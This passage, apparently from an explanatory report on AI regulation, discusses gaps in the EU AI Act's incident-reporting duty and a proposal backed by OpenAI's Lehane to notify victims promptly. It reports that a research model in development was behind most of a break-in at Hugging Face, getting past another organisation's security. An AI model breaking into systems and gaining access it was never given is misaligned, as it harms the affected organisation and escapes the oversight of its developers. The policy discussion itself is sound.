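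Much of this access is still voluntary, and the law has a gap similar to the one in testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this duty begins when a model is placed on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty may therefore not cover the research model behind most of the break-in. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports a legal duty to notify victims promptly when a model in development or testing gets past another organisation's security and gains material access to its protected systems.
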